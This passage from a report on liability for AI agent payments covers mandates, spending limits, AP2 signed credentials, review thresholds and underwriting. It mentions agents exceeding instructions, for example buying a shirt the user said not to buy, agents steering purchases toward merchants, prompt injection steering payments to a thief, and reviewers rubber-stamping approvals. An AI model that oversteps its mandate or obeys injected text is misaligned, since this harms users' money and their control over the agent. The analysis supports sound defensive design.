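Some of the fraud probably moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover. Losses from scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Preventing fraud and running the scheme cost the industry an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. The main estimate of the scheme's net benefit is £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused all of the increase in international scams, and if later-reported scams fell in line with the others, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

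Frontier Economics found no evidence for critics' worry that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The PSR (2026) reported that, over 18 months, banks rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. But only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so it could hardly have made most of them careless. A firm deciding whether to spend $10,000 a year on reviewing its AI agent would probably know exactly what its bank had to refund, so it might respond differently.

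The UK experience is most relevant to (c), if the thief received the $50,000 in a bank account. Making the receiving bank pay a share would give it a reason to notice and freeze the account. The UK evidence has little bearing on (d), which involved no thief, or on direct transfers between crypto wallets. It also doesn't show that an equal split would work for an operator and a developer, because the right shares depend on what each party's precautions cost and prevent.

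### Two proposals for AI agents

During a panel at the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned US payments company, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds a shopper's instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). A provider can improve the software and can usually afford to pay, while a bank may see what the AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The proposal would suit the forbidden token purchase in (b).

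The strongest objection is that users would have less reason to supervise. In the earlier example, making the developer fully liable led to the fix but no review, at a total cost of $26,000 instead of $18,500. Users would also have less reason to write careful instructions, and the two sides would then argue about what "cash-like" meant. A provider could reasonably accept liability for breaches of clear limits, but not for every purchase a customer later regrets. The rule also wouldn't address (d), because the AI agent never exceeded its instructions.

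Wagman proposes a broader system with three parts. Mandates would record what the user wants and which decisions need approval, as well as a spending limit. Rules would settle liability in advance, for example based on which party could prevent each kind of harm at the lowest cost. AI agents would also owe their users a duty of loyalty, because a platform that earns money from merchants may steer purchases towards those merchants. Spot checks would often miss this bias, since each purchase might look reasonable on its own.

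Wagman cites the chip-card shift as a model for settling liability in advance. The main difficulty is that the chip-card rule depended on a simple fact, whether each side had adopted chips, while the cheapest way to prevent an AI agent's mistake may be unclear even afterward. In (d), the best result required action from both the firm and the developer. Wagman also expects private standards to be weak on liability, because every company involved would prefer someone else to pay. A legislature or regulator would therefore probably have to write the rules.

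Such rules would be easier to apply if, like the chip-card model, they tied liability to specific controls. An operator that set no limit on total trading would pay for (d), and a developer that left a known flaw unrepaired would pay for (c). The US market access rule already requires brokers to maintain automatic limits, so regulators have experience checking them. Some losses would still occur even if everyone had the required controls. The operator is the most sensible party to bear these by default, because it decides how much money the AI agent controls, but it would need enough insurance or capital to pay.

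## Writing the allocation and the limits into the agent's mandate

An operator and the owners of the money can tie liability to specific controls by contract, without a new law, but the contract binds only the people who sign it. An honest seller who never saw the limits may still be able to rely on apparent authority, so limits work best if the wallet enforces them or the seller can read them.

### What to settle before the agent gets a key

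Each of these items decides an argument that the parties might otherwise have after a loss.

1. **Consent.** The owners should agree in writing that the operator may use an AI agent, and for which tasks. This settles whether handing over the key was a forbidden delegation. In (d), it could make the difference between a claim for $500,000 and no claim at all.
2. **Assets and payees.** A list of approved tokens and payees decides whether a transaction was within the operator's authority. People can argue about what "cash-like" means, but not about whether a token is on a list. Payees should be listed by account number or wallet address, since a thief can easily put a supplier's name on an invoice.
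3. **Spending limits.** The agent needs one limit per transaction and another on each day's total. These help to decide whether the operator was careless in letting losses grow.
4. **Human approval.** The agreement should name the transactions that need a person's approval and what that person must check. This bears on whether the operator supervised the agent properly.
5. **Revocation.** The parties should settle who can cancel the key, at what hours and how fast. If the AI agent in (d) makes its forty trades in an hour, every 15 minutes of delay adds $125,000 to the loss. A deadline also decides who bears the trades made after the members have told the firm to stop.
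6. **Records.** The operator should keep the agent's instructions, the documents it read, its transactions and any approvals, because these may be the only proof of what went wrong. The agreement can make the operator bear any loss that it cannot document.
7. **Who pays.** The agreement should name a payer for each kind of failure, including mistakes that happen even though the operator was careful. Any exoneration clause should say whether it covers the AI agent's errors.

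### How a recorded payment mandate works

Limits that exist only in the AI agent's instructions depend on the agent following them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who hands an agent a credit card number and tells it to stay within a budget. The paper proposes giving the agent a signed digital credential instead. A business could use the credential to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. The business could then enforce the spending limit itself.

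Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies this idea to purchases. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is now taking over the technical work on it. AP2 uses two kinds of signed record. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it.

One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000, and who will be away when they go on sale. The purchase would work roughly like this:

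1. The AI agent turns the request into limits, such as a list of acceptable tickets and a maximum price, and shows them to the user.
2. The user approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls, for example with a fingerprint. The user's own key or the agent's provider then signs them as "open" mandates, which also identify the agent's key.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the seller signs a record of the order and its price.
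4. The AI agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that particular order.
5. The seller and the payment companies use ordinary code to check the signatures and confirm that the order is within the limits. They then issue signed receipts.

If the user is present, they approve the final order directly. A seller who is unsure what an absent user wanted can require the user to come back and confirm.

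AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. This would help in (c), because hidden text might get the agent to try to pay a thief but could not add the thief to a list of payees that the user had already signed.

In a dispute, these records can show which limits the user approved, what the seller offered, and whether the order complied. They are stronger evidence if the user's own key signed the limits. If the provider signed them, then in a dispute with the user, its evidence that the user agreed is its own signature.

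Limits on total spending are harder to enforce because someone has to keep a running total. Suppose $10,000 remains and the agent submits two $8,000 payments at once. Both could pass if the system checked each one separately against the $10,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential for each payment, so the second payment would fail. The system also checks the agent's current authority against the organisation's own records for each payment, which would help after the members had dismissed the firm.

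The card industry is working on something similar. EMVCo, the technical body that writes the chip-card specifications, has drafted a framework that would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### What the record cannot prove

A valid mandate does not prove that the AI agent understood the instruction. Under AP2, the agent in the concert example turns "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable tickets. If the list includes seats at the back and the user approves it without noticing, the records will show a purchase that complied with every limit. The agent may also make a poor choice from a good list. AP2's limits reduce the damage from these mistakes but do not prevent them.

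Sometimes the user's instruction never reaches the retailer or the payment service. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. A retailer that required a signed mandate for each purchase would have refused the order, unless an earlier mandate still covered it.

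In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require records that connect different companies' systems.

AP2 provides evidence but does not decide who pays, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the details of dispute resolution out of scope. The parties' agreement should therefore cover what happens if the signed limits differ from the original instruction. In (b), if the members asked for cash-like tokens but the firm's signed list included a speculative one, the firm should bear the resulting loss because it was responsible for turning the members' words into a list.

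### When a human check is worth its cost

Reviewing a payment is worthwhile if the review prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. The expected saving is the size of the payment, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong and the chance that the reviewer notices the error.

Suppose a check costs $4, one payment in 1,000 is wrong and lost entirely, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. The check is worth its cost only for payments above $4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.6), or about $6,667. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, that threshold rises to $20,000.

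The threshold should also depend on the type of payment. If one in 50 first payments to new payees is wrong, it is worth having a reviewer check those above about $333, even though the same reviewer should skip a $5,000 payment to a regular supplier.

### How often people simply approve

The best measurements of how often reviewers catch errors come from software development, where AI agents ask permission to run commands. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

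Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Checking pays above |
|---|---|
| 60% | $6,667 |
| 20% | $20,000 |
| 13.6% (average in Anthropic's test) | $29,412 |
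| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | $80,000 |

At 5%, no payment within the fund's $50,000 cap would be worth checking.

These rates may be too pessimistic for payments. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and a bookkeeper may find a wrong amount easier to spot than a programmer finds a dangerous command. Anthropic was also explaining its decision to default to an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But human approval also failed in a user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went too far and were still carried out.

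More informative approval requests may help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that requests often show a command without its effect, and that many uninformative requests lead users to allow everything. For a payment, the reviewer should see the invoice, the amount and the payee's history together. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests asking for extra confirmation when an action is hard to reverse, which would apply to most crypto transfers.

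Asking for approval less often may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that users read the plans, though they may simply disagree with plans more often. A firm could therefore ask its reviewer to approve a weekly list of payments instead of sending fifty separate requests.

These findings weaken the common defence that a human was in the loop. If a reviewer approved every payment within two seconds, the members could argue that nobody was really supervising the agent.

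*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists better evidence of real review, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers change or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted errors. A firm that plants an error every week and records the result would know its reviewer's catch rate and could use it to set its threshold.

### Putting money behind a promise to pay

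A promise to cover losses is worth little if the firm cannot keep it. The members can ask for three kinds of protection:

- **Operator capital** is money that the firm must keep available for claims. In the earlier example, the firm would start doing spot reviews once it had about $143,000 at stake. Its owners could reach that level by adding $43,000 to its $100,000 and pledging the whole amount to the members.
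- **A bond** is a promise by another company, called a surety, to pay if the firm does not meet its obligations. A bond for $357,000 would bring the total protection to $500,000. The surety would normally try to recover its payment from the firm, so it has a reason to check the firm's finances and controls first.
- **Escrow** means that a third party holds money until certain conditions are met. It works well for the firm's fee, which the members could release after an annual review. It works less well for the fund itself, because the AI agent needs access to the money to trade.

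Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, combine these ideas in the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source system for settling payments to AI agents and compensating their users. In their example, a user wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that sets a $2 fee and defines success and failure.
2. The user puts the fee in escrow.
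3. An underwriter, which takes on the risk of failure in return for a premium, assesses the job. It asks the user for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 in collateral.
4. If both accept, the agent gets access to the $10. If either refuses, the user can cancel or go ahead without cover.
5. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt as evidence.
6. An evaluator decides whether the job succeeded. The provider receives the fee if it did, and the user gets it back if it did not. If the failure is covered, the provider may lose its collateral, and the underwriter compensates the user up to an agreed limit.

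If the firm counts as the user in a fund, it could decline cover at step 4 and take the risk with the members' money. The members' agreement should require the members' consent before the firm does this.

Hua and colleagues tested the system in a simulation of 5,000 transactions, with an average failure rate of 15%. They did not try to match real failure rates. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged exactly its expected loss, users' losses fell by 61%. When it charged twice as much, they fell by 24%, because fewer users bought cover. These figures do not subtract the premiums users paid, so they overstate the benefit.

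The underwriter became insolvent when it charged only its expected loss, but adding 10% to the premium kept it solvent. It did much worse when it failed to recognise any of the risk. Cover was then so cheap that 82% of users took it, and the underwriter lost about $67,000.

Pricing the risk is the main unsolved problem, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. An underwriter that overestimates the risk will require too much collateral from reliable providers, and one that underestimates it may be unable to pay claims. An update to the model can make old data misleading, and a new form of prompt injection could cause many failures at once if it worked on every agent that used the same model.

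*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a recognised safety standard would tell underwriters which controls to check. That would help them reject badly run operators, but they would still need to know how often well-run ones fail.

### The fund's mandate, rewritten

A better agreement between the firm and the members might contain these terms:

1. The firm may use an AI agent to pay the fund's bills and trade its tokens.
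2. The wallet can buy only listed tokens and send money only to listed addresses. Two employees must approve any change to either list, and the AI agent cannot make changes.
3. Each supplier payment must match a purchase order entered by an employee.
4. No transaction may exceed $50,000, and no day's total may exceed $100,000. After every $200,000 of token purchases, the wallet stops buying until an employee has reviewed the whole portfolio.
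5. An employee must approve any supplier payment above $7,000. The firm tests its reviewers with planted errors and reports the results to the members.
6. The firm or the members' representative can cancel the key at any time, with effect within five minutes.
7. When selling tokens, the AI agent may give buyers the issuer's terms but may not make its own claims about a token.
8. The firm pays for breaches of these terms and for the AI agent's mistakes, even if its staff were careful. It also pays for any loss that it cannot document. The members bear ordinary market losses on listed tokens.
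9. The firm pledges $143,000 to the members as security.

The $7,000 threshold is based on the assumption that reviewers catch about 60% of errors, so the firm should raise it if the tests show that they catch fewer.

| | Effect of the new mandate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Overpaid invoice | Prevents it | The $48,000 payment does not match the $4,800 purchase order |
| (b) Forbidden token | Prevents it | The token is not on the list |
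| (c) Payment to a thief | Prevents it, unless the thief's address gets onto the list | The wallet blocks unlisted addresses, and the firm pays if the list is wrong |
| (d) Losing trades | Mostly leaves it alone | The members still bear market losses |
| (e) False promise to a buyer | Only assigns the loss | The firm pays, but the wallet cannot check what the AI agent tells buyers |

In (e), the agreement does not bind the buyer, who may still be able to sue the members or cancel the sale. If the buyer wins damages from the members, the members can recover the money from the firm under term 8.

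In (d), the review after $200,000 of purchases could limit the loss to $50,000 if prices had already fallen by 25% and the reviewer stopped the trading. But if prices fell only after the agent had invested the whole fund, the members would still lose $500,000. The surest way to reduce that risk is to give the agent less money. If its wallet held only $400,000, the same fall in prices would cost the members $100,000.
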